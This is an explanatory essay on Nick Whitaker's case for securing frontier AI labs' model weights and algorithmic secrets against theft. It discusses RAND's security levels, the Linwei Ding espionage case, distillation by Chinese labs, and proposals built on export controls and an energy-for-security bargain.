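# Nick Whitaker on Securing Frontier AI Labs and Model Weights Against Theft

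## What can be stolen from an AI lab, and how RAND grades the defences

Nick Whitaker writes about technology policy and is a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. He is a founding editor of *Works in Progress*, a magazine on science, technology and economics that joined the payments company Stripe in 2022. He was previously a technology and security policy fellow at RAND, a nonprofit that researches public policy. When the Center for AI Policy interviewed him for its podcast in 2024, he was also chief operating officer of an AI investment fund in the San Francisco Bay Area.

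Whitaker (2024), in *A Playbook for AI Policy*, argues that the United States cannot keep its technological lead unless its AI companies' key secrets are secure. He writes that these companies are highly vulnerable to hacking and espionage, and that a foreign adversary that got inside one could steal the techniques for making the most capable models.

Whitaker is writing about frontier labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A spy inside one would look for the weights of its models or the unpublished methods used to make them.

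### Weights, methods and copied answers

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Developers begin with an architecture, a fixed arrangement of calculations, and training on huge quantities of data adjusts the numbers inside it until the model does its work well. The weights are stored in a file. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) put the size of a frontier model's file in the terabytes and expected it to grow. The developer keeps copies on the servers where it trains the model, experiments on it and answers customers' questions. Customers send questions and receive answers without getting access to the file. Most of the developer's own staff can also work through a restricted interface. This is partly why RAND chose to study weights, since a single large file is easier to guard than an idea.

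A thief who gets the file needs little else. Running the model takes chips, at a cost that RAND estimated at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), and knowledge of the architecture, which the structure of the file may reveal. The thief avoids the cost of training, reported at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and can run the copy without usage limits or monitoring. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Whitaker said that a spy who copies the weights gets the entire system, whereas a spy on an atomic bomb project might get the blueprints. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked and could not be recovered, and cites press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

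Whitaker uses "algorithmic secrets" to mean the mathematical optimisations that labs apply in training to get a better model from the same computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the weights report, defines them more broadly to include any novel technique or design know-how that materially improves an AI system, whether it applies to the main training, to later refinement or to running the finished model more cheaply. A secret may fit in a few sentences or run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and the same one may exist at once in a code repository, a design document, a slide deck for management and a researcher's head. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the one behind the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

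Sources disagree about how many people know such things. Whitaker writes in an endnote that relatively few employees have access to a lab's key secrets, let alone its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND accept that a small team can keep some techniques to itself, but they say many are useless until engineers and support staff across the company apply them. RAND's 2024 report had already observed that many more people need to know a model's architecture than need its weights. RAND's account is probably more reliable, because its researchers interviewed 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies for the 2024 report, while Whitaker's endnote cites an essay by one former OpenAI employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner.

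To use a stolen method, a thief needs chips, data and engineers good enough to train a model with it, or a buyer who has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people grade a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. A spy who obtained it before publication would not have gained a model, but could have improved every language model they went on to train. Such advantages last from weeks to years, until rivals find the same trick or a better one. Someone who steals the weights can also work out some of the methods from them. Whitaker ranks the methods above the weights.

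Distillation copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, which requires no break-in. RAND's 2024 report still lists it among the attacks on weights because the report covers mimicry as well as theft.

### Thirty-eight attacks and five classes of attacker

Sella Nevo and five co-authors wrote the 2024 report because AI companies had begun to promise security in proportion to each model's dangers, but the companies and the officials who dealt with them had no common measure of how much security that meant. The team interviewed 32 experts, including information security specialists from national security agencies and AI labs, and read academic, commercial and government sources.

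From this material RAND compiled 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, in nine categories. An attack made the list if the team found evidence that someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The attacks range from ordinary hacking (unpatched software, stolen passwords, a forgotten second copy of the weights) to tampering with suppliers, bribery, extortion, planting job candidates, armed break-ins and military takeover. Not all of them are expensive. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

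The experts then scored each attack from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation by a given class of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company with basic protection. The published scores are rough midpoints of the experts' opinions, not calculated means, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. Eight of the 38 attacks look infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that plans only against criminals may overlook them.

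RAND labels the attackers by "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines each class by what stands behind one operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions:

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
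| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

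OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and disgruntled researchers, who have far less money and skill than a syndicate but already have a pass to the building. RAND groups them because a sound defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap.

### The five security levels

Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the attacker class of the same number, and each includes every safeguard of the levels below it. RAND generally assigned a safeguard to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it prevents, then adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts. SL1 and SL2 amount to good corporate practice, thoroughly applied. They include multifactor authentication and prompt software updates, and SL2 also requires weights to be kept only on servers, with no copies on laptops.

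A system at SL3 "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". The developer has to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access, so it gathers the weights on dedicated, centrally controlled machines, reduces the number of people with access, and lets them use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. RAND also includes at this level the measures in NIST SP 800-171, the US standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information held by outside organisations.

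SL4 is meant to defend against "most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions", which include many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored hacking teams. At this level, RAND no longer relies on software alone at critical points. It calls for confidential computing, in which the hardware shields the weights from the rest of the machine while the chip is working with them, and for hardware limits on how fast data can leave. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days to get out, though the same limit doesn't protect a secret short enough to fit in a sentence. Personnel measures are also stricter, with occasional integrity tests for employees and vetting of investors and others in positions of influence.

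RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 attacks, the few operations that the strongest states care about most. Except for copies in production use, the weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. Anyone who goes near the weights is supervised, and protection matches what the US government requires for its Top Secret compartmented information. The developer needs eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach.

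The scale is more reliable at its lower levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed in principle about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights must fall to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable, and there was a similar disagreement over speed limits on outgoing data. Secrecy is part of the problem, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the high-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of publicly known cases would therefore understate the threat. The upper levels rest on informed judgement rather than tests, and RAND offers them as benchmarks, not as a standard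 for certifying compliance.

### Whitaker's shorthand

In City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, Whitaker writes that it would take SL3 to stop cyber criminals, SL4 to stop North Korea and SL5 to stop China. This summary is serviceable for a reader in Congress, but RAND defines its classes by the resources and priority an attacker gives to a particular operation, not by country, so one government can belong to two classes. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it reserves OC5 for the handful they care about most. If China is among those nations, a lab at SL4 would likely withstand most Chinese operations, and would need SL5 only against one that was among Beijing's highest priorities.

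Whitaker's version takes that high priority for granted. This is reasonable for the weights of a leading model, but it is a guess about Chinese intentions. In the Center for AI Policy interview he comes closer to RAND's reasoning, saying that much stricter security will be necessary once AI systems are powerful enough to become key targets for state espionage. The North Korean part of the shorthand is better supported. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, and a single OC5 operation could cost more than that.

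The label for SL3 leaves out insiders. That matters because the one theft Whitaker describes, in both the article and the *Playbook*, was allegedly committed by an insider. In March 2024 US authorities arrested Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on charges of taking more than 500 confidential files on AI. The newspaper report Whitaker cites linked Ding to Chinese groups. On RAND's scale this looks like an OC3 case with a Chinese connection, and a scheme that sorts threats by country has no category for it. "Stop" is also too strong a verb for any of the levels, because RAND hedges them carefully.

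The *Playbook* does not use the scale. Its 100 endnotes cite RAND studies on military AI and biological attacks but not the weights report, although RAND had revised that report in June 2024, the month before the *Playbook* appeared. Whitaker uses the levels only in the article and the interview, and not quite consistently. He puts Google DeepMind below SL3 in the article and, speaking from memory, below SL2 in the interview.

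The 2024 levels also differ from the *Playbook* in scope, since they deliberately grade only the protection of weights, while the *Playbook* is mainly concerned with methods. RAND had no scale for methods until July 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published five parallel levels against the same five classes of attacker. These depend much more than the weights levels do on dividing knowledge among people, so that no single employee can give everything away. At level 4 the developer restricts its researchers' foreign travel, and at level 5 it forbids remote work on the protected methods and may house staff on site. A lab can aim for different levels on the two scales. RAND gives the example of a company that pursues level 4 for its weights but stays at level 2 for its methods because it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

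## Why Whitaker puts lab security first, and whether methods matter more than weights

Whitaker thinks a lab's methods are more valuable to a thief than its weights, so he would not make the choice RAND's example company makes. Lab security is the first item under the first principle of the *Playbook*. He makes the case for it in under two pages and leaves much of the reasoning to the endnotes.

Whitaker argues that AI will probably become the single key military technology, so the United States has to stay ahead. He attributes the American lead mainly to people, because the best scientists develop the best algorithms. But a rival who learns an algorithm can use it as well as its inventor can, so the lead lasts only as long as the algorithms stay secret. If the labs are as easy to penetrate as he believes, a foreign government could wipe out the lead without matching American talent. He therefore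 argues that guarding these secrets would curb adversaries more effectively than export controls on advanced AI chips, which were already in force.

Whitaker told City Journal (2024) that the labs had published most of their research up to 2022, and that he expected their products to diverge as some labs discovered important new algorithms and others did not. If he is right, the labs will have more secrets worth stealing each year. In the Center for AI Policy interview, he said that a lead in AI would let the United States set the terms on which other countries develop it, and would give American developers time to be careful. A theft would undo both benefits, so he called lab security the top priority for the coming year.

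The argument depends on the labs having weak security, but he gives little evidence that they do. According to an endnote, most labs "are thought to have substantial cyber-vulnerabilities", and the only actual theft in the *Playbook* is the one prosecutors attributed to Linwei Ding.

### The Ding case

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. The job gave him access to confidential files on the chips and the software that controls them. According to *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the March 2024 indictment, Ding began copying these files in May 2022. He pasted their contents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. This got them past Google's software for catching confidential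 data on its way out. Within a year he had uploaded more than 500 files.

Three weeks after the first upload, a young Chinese technology company offered to make Ding its chief technology officer. He spent five months in China, where he helped the company raise money, and then founded his own AI company. One of his company's documents contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform. In December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance, which made it look as if he was at work when he was in China.

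In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he stole more than two thousand pages, covering the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. As evidence that he meant to help the Chinese state, prosecutors cited, among other things, his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai.

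In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft counts, although the evidence showed thefts that were "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Each of those counts carried up to ten years in prison. Ding got 11 months and 29 days in all, Rosen (2026) reported in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese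 entities over trade secret theft*.

Whitaker's account of the case in the City Journal interview is roughly right. He said that Ding was "not a James Bond criminal mastermind", and the judge evidently agreed. But Whitaker said that Ding emailed the files to himself and to friends in China, while the Justice Department says that Ding uploaded them to a cloud account and later downloaded them to his own computer.

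The case is good evidence that an employee with ordinary office software could take secrets from a leading AI company for most of a year. It is weaker evidence for the rest of Whitaker's argument, because the court found no proof of intent to help a foreign state and the files contained no model weights. Judging by the charges, they also didn't contain the training methods that Whitaker values most. Some of the software might count as an algorithmic secret under RAND's broad definition, but the chip designs would not.

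It also fits awkwardly with his view of the threat. Whitaker writes that cyber-espionage might be a greater risk to labs than spying by employees, "the recent example of Linwei Ding notwithstanding", partly because few employees have access to the key secrets. But Whitaker cites a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner on this point, and that essay put the number of people with access in the thousands across the labs. Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens at a given lab needed to know the details of any one breakthrough, and that a spy could learn a great deal at parties in San Francisco.

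Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts at RAND's 2025 workshop on methods also consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. The experts worried about employees who reveal information in conversation or at conferences as well as about recruited spies. One conviction cannot settle the matter, because a competent state intrusion may never be detected, let alone prosecuted. But Whitaker's emphasis on hacking suits weights, which fill a very large file, better than it suits the methods he ranks above them. RAND's third level of protection for methods includes clipboard controls, which are aimed at the kind of copying that Ding did.

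### What two years of stolen methods would be worth

Whitaker puts secrets above chips partly because he thinks stolen secrets would bring larger gains. He writes that better chips bring marginal advantages, while stealing two years of algorithmic improvements "could easily lead to order-of-magnitude model improvements at no additional cost". His evidence comes from ImageNet, which he describes as an AI but which is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result on ImageNet every nine months.

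If the requirement halves every *h* months, then *t* months of progress divide it by 2^(*t*/*h*). For two years at Whitaker's rate:

2^(24/9) ≈ 6.3

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a figure for language models, which are closer to what the frontier labs build. Between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which gives:

2^(24/8) = 8

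Neither result quite reaches an order of magnitude (a factor of ten), so Whitaker's estimate is a little high. Reaching it would take about 30 months at the first rate and 27 at the second. Aschenbrenner assumed half an order of magnitude a year, which does give a factor of ten after two years.

These numbers measure savings in computing power. With an eightfold gain, a training run that once needed 80,000 chips for a month needs only 10,000 to reach the same score, or the developer can keep all 80,000 and train as if it had 640,000. The resulting model will be better, but not necessarily eight times as capable. Whitaker himself explains in another endnote that the scaling laws of AI predict a technical measure of error, and that the step from there to ability is less certain. "Model improvements" is therefore too strong a phrase.

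The two-year figure also assumes that the thief starts from nothing. Much of the progress in these measurements came from published research, and a thief gains only what it did not already have. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* puts the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones at about seven months since 2023. Even if inferior methods caused the whole lag, which is a generous assumption for Whitaker's case, stealing seven months of progress would, at RAND's rate, be equivalent to multiplying the thief's computing power by 2^(7/8), or about 1.8.

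For comparison, the same article cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 in which the United States had 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 percent, a ratio of just over five to one. A rival two years behind in methods could more than make up for such a gap by stealing them, but a rival seven months behind could not. Whitaker's comparison with chip controls is therefore sound for a country far behind in research but doubtful for China today. Lab security and chip controls also support each other, because better methods multiply the value of whatever chips a developer has.

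### Whether methods matter more than weights

Whitaker writes in endnote 58 of the *Playbook* that algorithmic secrets matter more than weights, although most discussion of AI security has concerned the theft of weights. Someone who has the secrets can train more powerful models in future. The weights are enough to re-create a model, but "relatively little can be done to make that model more powerful".

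Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew much the same distinction. They conclude that certain methods are in some respects "more strategically valuable than any single model", because a stolen method can improve successive generations of models. They hedge this claim more than Whitaker does and leave each company to decide which of its assets deserve protection.

His reason for the ranking is weaker than the ranking itself. The same RAND authors describe techniques that developers can apply after the main training, often cheaply, to make a model much more capable without fully retraining it. A thief who had both the weights and a few of these techniques would have a better model than the original. A simple ranking obscures the fact that weights and methods are worth more together than separately.

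A few months later, in the Center for AI Policy interview, Whitaker sounded more concerned about the weights. He said lab security was urgent because a spy who copies them gets the entire system. He did not withdraw the endnote, and later in the interview he said that algorithmic secrets should be treated like other sensitive military secrets. But he was now talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people at most intellectual work, and the weights of such a system would be valuable in themselves.

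Aschenbrenner had made that dependence on time explicit. He wanted labs to protect their methods at once, because they were already working on the breakthroughs that AGI would require. He thought the weights of GPT-4 would do China little good. He most feared the theft of weights for a model that could do AI research by itself, since a rival could use it to catch up. He added that labs had to start preparing early to protect such weights, because the preparations would take years. Endnote 58 gives methods priority over weights, but leaves out the later danger of stolen weights and the need to prepare for it early.

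The second half matters more as models get better at research. A rival developer that stole a model of the kind Aschenbrenner describes would gain a research assistant as well as a product, and could use the model to look for the methods it had failed to steal. That would weaken the claim that a thief can do little to improve on stolen weights.

The thief's gain is harder to estimate, because the thief might lack the chips and data to test the model's proposals. Endnote 58 was a reasonable judgement about the models of mid-2024, but Aschenbrenner's version also allows for stronger models.

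Even where methods are worth more than weights, a lab should not necessarily spend money on protecting them first. A lab can confine its weights to servers, but its researchers need the methods in their daily work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think completely isolating methods is extremely difficult and possibly infeasible, and they expect strong protection for methods to interfere more with daily work than equivalent protection for weights. They also found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend. Someone who steals the weights can learn some of the methods behind them, so a lab that wants to keep its methods secret has to secure its weights too.

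### Whether distillation makes theft unnecessary

Whitaker's argument also assumes that a rival has to get inside a lab. In a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI described a way to catch up from outside. They said six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies regard distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. The companies reach the models through intermediaries that hide who is asking, and save money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

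Distillation seriously challenges the idea that a rival needs to steal model weights. It is cheap, it puts no agent at risk, and a company can repeat it whenever an American lab releases a better model. Getting caught has few consequences. Just Security recounts Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese labs had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. If a company can stay about seven months behind through distillation, a billion-dollar operation to steal a lab's weights would put it ahead of where it would otherwise be by about seven months.

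The reply is that distillation yields only a partial copy. The student model learns from the answers its makers request, and they still need chips and a capable model of their own to train. According to the agencies, DeepSeek targeted particular skills such as legal work, drafting and question answering. American companies can also make distillation less effective, and the agencies advise them to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect it. Just Security's article, which argues for sanctions on the Chinese labs, concedes that outsiders cannot easily measure how much capability any one campaign transfers.

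The advisory does not settle that question, and some of its dates seem inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and say the company used the results to train its R1 and V3 models. But they list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek supposedly copied, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of the Chinese models, though they do not say so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, and they count distillation among them.

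Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query. It cannot copy a model that a lab keeps for its own research, and it reveals little about how the lab trained the models it sells. A rival that wants the private model or the training methods still has to steal them or wait for a leak. For models already on the market, this supports Whitaker's ranking, because a rival can buy much of what the weights would give it but not the methods. Distillation also limits what his remedy can achieve, since a lab with perfect security would still be selling answers to the public.

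## What Whitaker asks of government, and the rival proposals

Whitaker wants the government to control what AI labs send abroad and to regulate how well they guard what they keep. He would use export law for both, because the United States already uses it to keep weapons and sensitive technology from hostile countries.

### Why he prefers EAR to ITAR

The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and technology developed for military use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" technology that companies develop mainly for the commercial market but that also has important military uses. ITAR is generally stricter. Only US persons may work with the technology it covers, and a company needs approval before it sends related technical data abroad.

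Whitaker considers ITAR a poor fit for AI labs, which depend on foreign researchers and often do little business with the military. About two-thirds of PhD students in AI and machine learning at American universities come from abroad. ITAR also does not focus on cybersecurity, and he thinks hackers may be a greater danger to labs than disloyal employees.

He therefore wants BIS to write new rules under EAR for companies whose advanced AI systems have substantial military uses. These companies would have to meet at least NIST SP 800-171, the government's standard for sensitive but unclassified information. BIS would also weigh a company's cybersecurity when deciding on export licences, since a licence offers little protection if a foreign government can hack the company that holds it. This addition is essential to his plan because ordinary export controls bind sellers but don't prevent theft.

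In his 2024 City Journal article, apparently the one the Center for AI Policy lists as *Keeping on the Cutting Edge*, Whitaker goes further and wants BIS to have the power to run security checks on non-US staff at AI labs, regulate cloud computing and stop exports of model weights. The ENFORCE Act, then before Congress, was meant to provide such powers, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. He also wants labs to train their models inside the United States, and warns that data centres in the Gulf would not be secure. The *Playbook* proposes federal research money for better cybersecurity, from funders such as the defence research agency DARPA. It also proposes faster green cards for AI specialists, along with security vetting of applicants from adversary countries.

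In the Center for AI Policy interview, Whitaker said that controls on a militarily useful model would bar a lab from selling the weights to a hostile government or letting it use the model online. They would also bar employees from publishing the lab's algorithmic secrets or taking a job with a state-affiliated company in a hostile country. The job restriction would have applied to Linwei Ding only if his Chinese employer had state ties.

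EAR also creates a problem for foreign staff. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If BIS controlled the export of a lab's methods, the lab might need a licence before some of its own researchers could see them. Whitaker says the new rules must allow for the labs' dependence on foreign talent, but he doesn't say how. His proposed security checks might serve as a basis for such licences. Without some such arrangement, EAR could have many of the drawbacks he sees in ITAR.

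### What SP 800-171 would stop

Under SP 800-171, contractors, universities and other outside organisations must limit access to people who need it, verify users' identities, keep records of activity, screen staff and prepare for security incidents. Whitaker calls it a baseline that many consider best practice even where it isn't required.

NIST did not design this baseline, SP 800-171, to defeat the best state hackers. It published a separate supplement, SP 800-172, for organisations that face "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, patient attackers who often work for governments. RAND accordingly rates SP 800-171 at SL3 on its scale, below the levels meant for state hackers.

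Whitaker says he wants the standard to ensure that foreign states cannot easily get lab secrets through cyberattacks. The floor is too low for that, although his phrase "or more stringent" leaves room to raise it. Even that floor would have improved security in 2024 if he was right that Google DeepMind, widely thought to have the best security in the industry, had graded itself below SL3.

### Security that rises with capability

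In the Center for AI Policy interview, Whitaker said labs would need to move beyond SP 800-171 in steps as models advance. The next generation of models would start with that standard. Later models would get the protection that military contractors give to advanced weapons or nuclear submarines, and then security like that of the Manhattan Project. He hoped AGI would get even stronger protection, because Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. He would accept laxer security if AI progressed more slowly than he expected.

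Whitaker understood from cybersecurity specialists that imposing the strictest possible rules at the outset would be neither feasible nor desirable. A gradual approach also saves companies from paying to protect harmless models as if they were weapons. But the plan needs a way to tell when a model warrants the next step, and Whitaker doesn't specify a test for each step. The *Playbook* comes closest to providing one. It proposes that labs and the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body at the time, evaluate any model trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. They would check whether it could help build weapons of mass destruction, assist military operations or spread by itself. If it proved to be a significant military asset, BIS would control its export.

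This sequence suits weights better than methods. A lab can test a finished model and tighten security before releasing it. But its researchers may discover the methods behind the model months or years earlier, when there is nothing to test, and a spy could steal them while the lab was still following SP 800-171. By Whitaker's own ranking, the lab should protect its methods before it can tell from the models how valuable those methods are. It would also have to start work on the highest levels of security long before any test showed they were needed.

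### Energy in return for security

The *Playbook* recommends more energy production and better lab security as separate policies. Whitaker combined them in the August 2024 City Journal interview. He said the power needed to train a leading model was growing tenfold every two years, from about 10 megawatts in 2022 to 100 in 2024, which implied a gigawatt in 2026. American labs were looking to the Gulf states for electricity, although some potential partners there had ties to the Chinese government.

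Whitaker proposed an "energy compromise". The government would reform permitting and open federal land to energy producers so that labs could train their models domestically. In return, it would ask the labs to "take the national security implication seriously". He expected the bargain to involve OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to a lesser extent companies such as Meta and Mistral. He did not specify the companies' duties in the interview.

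In early 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington innovation-policy think tank, published a much more detailed version. It proposed "Special Compute Zones", where the government would help companies build data-centre clusters of at least five gigawatts each. Suitable sites include federal land, existing nuclear plants and coal plants due to close. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power stations, and AI companies would have to invest in security strong enough to resist the most sophisticated attackers.

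The think tank also explains why labs do not already protect their valuable secrets properly, an argument missing from Whitaker's version. The cause is a market failure. A lab that spends heavily on security risks falling behind its competitors, while much of the harm from a theft falls on the public. If every company that wants fast permits has to meet the same standard, security no longer puts any one of them at a disadvantage. There are precedents, such as the CHIPS Act of 2022. Companies that took federal money under the act to build chip factories had to show how they would protect their manufacturing processes, and the Commerce Department could reclaim the money if they broke the conditions.

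The Institute for Progress lists seven standards and frameworks, including SP 800-171 and Level 3 of the Pentagon's certification programme for contractors, which deals with advanced persistent threats. It does not think all seven together are enough. It also wants intelligence agencies to warn data-centre operators about weaknesses, screen staff, track shipments of equipment and try to break in themselves.

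Either bargain depends on how badly the labs need what the government can offer. By the think tank's estimate, a data centre using Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $11,250 per chip each year in capital spending, and electricity added only about 5 percent to that. Fast access to power is therefore a stronger inducement than cheap power, because idle chips are expensive. But a lab has less reason to keep its promises once the power station is running, so the government would need continuing conditions, as in the CHIPS Act, to hold it to them.

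Permits are also tied to buildings, so they give the government more influence over the data centres that hold the weights than over a research office where people discuss methods. Whitaker's BIS rules would apply to the whole company, which makes them better suited to protecting the secrets he cares about most.

### Proposals for a larger government role

Harris and Harris (2025), who run the AI security advisory company Gladstone AI, report in *America's Superintelligence Project* that American labs believe they are about to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If the labs are right, the government has a much larger stake in their security than in an ordinary contractor's. Harris and Harris examine chip supply chains, power supplies, staff, signals that leak from equipment, and control of the AI itself. They also consider who would own, fund, and command a national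 project.

Their list covers dangers that a standard for office computers handles poorly. A lab can control every login and still receive chips that a foreign intelligence service tampered with in transit. Whitaker also cites the Manhattan Project, but as a standard of secrecy. He does not ask the government to own or run the labs, and elsewhere in the *Playbook* he calls for minimal regulation.

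Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, calls the American approach "dangerously inadequate" and thinks Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting the labs already. On that view, Whitaker's gradual increase in security gives spies time to steal things that nobody can get back. Whitaker would presumably reply, as he said in the podcast, that the strictest rules are not feasible at the start. That is partly convincing for methods, which researchers need every day. But he was speaking in 2024 about the models of that time. Under his own scheme, security requirements should have risen as models improved, so by 2026 he and Arnold may be closer than their wording suggests.

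The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues more narrowly that the models labs keep for internal use are the most advanced, and that companies cannot protect them without the government's help. This is persuasive because so many state attacks, according to RAND, remain secret, and a lab cannot prepare for methods that only intelligence agencies have seen. Whitaker mostly asks the government to set standards and pay for research, though he also wants it to help labs check employees for ties to foreign governments.

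### Open models

Putting a model's weights online exports them to every country, so supporters of open-weight models have reason to fear that a power to control exports of weights could be used to ban their work. Open models let outsiders study and adapt AI without a company's permission, and if American companies stopped publishing them, foreign developers could turn to Chinese ones. The EAR gives open models some protection by exempting software that is already widely available. The Harvard Law Review essay links this exemption to free access to information under the First Amendment.

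Whitaker shares much of this view. He counts America's open-source companies among its strengths in the City Journal article. In the City Journal interview, he said that BIS should have the power to restrict exports of models but should not use it yet, and that he was "highly opposed" to efforts to ban open source. Researchers had removed the safeguards from one of Meta's Llama models for less than $200, but he thought such a model was about as much help with biological weapons as a Google search. He said he would change his mind about a model that could serve as something like a weapon of mass destruction, just as even ardent defenders of gun rights do not want nuclear bombs freely distributed.

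This was a sensible position for the models of 2024. Applying it to stronger models requires someone to recognise the danger before publication, because no one can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The position is also in tension with his wish to keep methods secret, because weights give clues to the methods behind them. A lab that used its best methods in an open model could reveal some of them even if the model was far from dangerous. Whitaker can support both secrecy and openness only if the leading labs keep their most valuable methods out of the models they publish.

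### What the government has done since 2024

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration came close to adopting two of Whitaker's proposals. The AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and exempted open models. Whitaker would have kept the power to require licences in reserve until tests showed that a model was dangerous. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, complaining that it "stifled American innovation".

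President Biden also issued an order offering federal land for AI data centres and setting security requirements for the companies that used it. The order was an early form of the energy bargain, though the Institute for Progress criticised it for weak security rules, for insisting on clean energy and for lacking a full plan to speed up permits.

President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with one that speeds up permits for large data centres. Projects can qualify by size or cost, among other routes, and their sponsors take on no new duty to protect weights or methods. The labs got the faster permits they wanted from Whitaker's bargain, and the government gave up a chance to ask for better security in return. In its AI Action Plan, published the same day, the administration told defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to work with AI developers against hackers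 and insiders, but it did not make any level of security compulsory.

California went a little further with SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. A theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. The law also sets no minimum standard for defences, so a company could comply by accurately describing modest ones. Whitaker wanted a federal minimum that would have applied regardless of what a company wrote in its framework.

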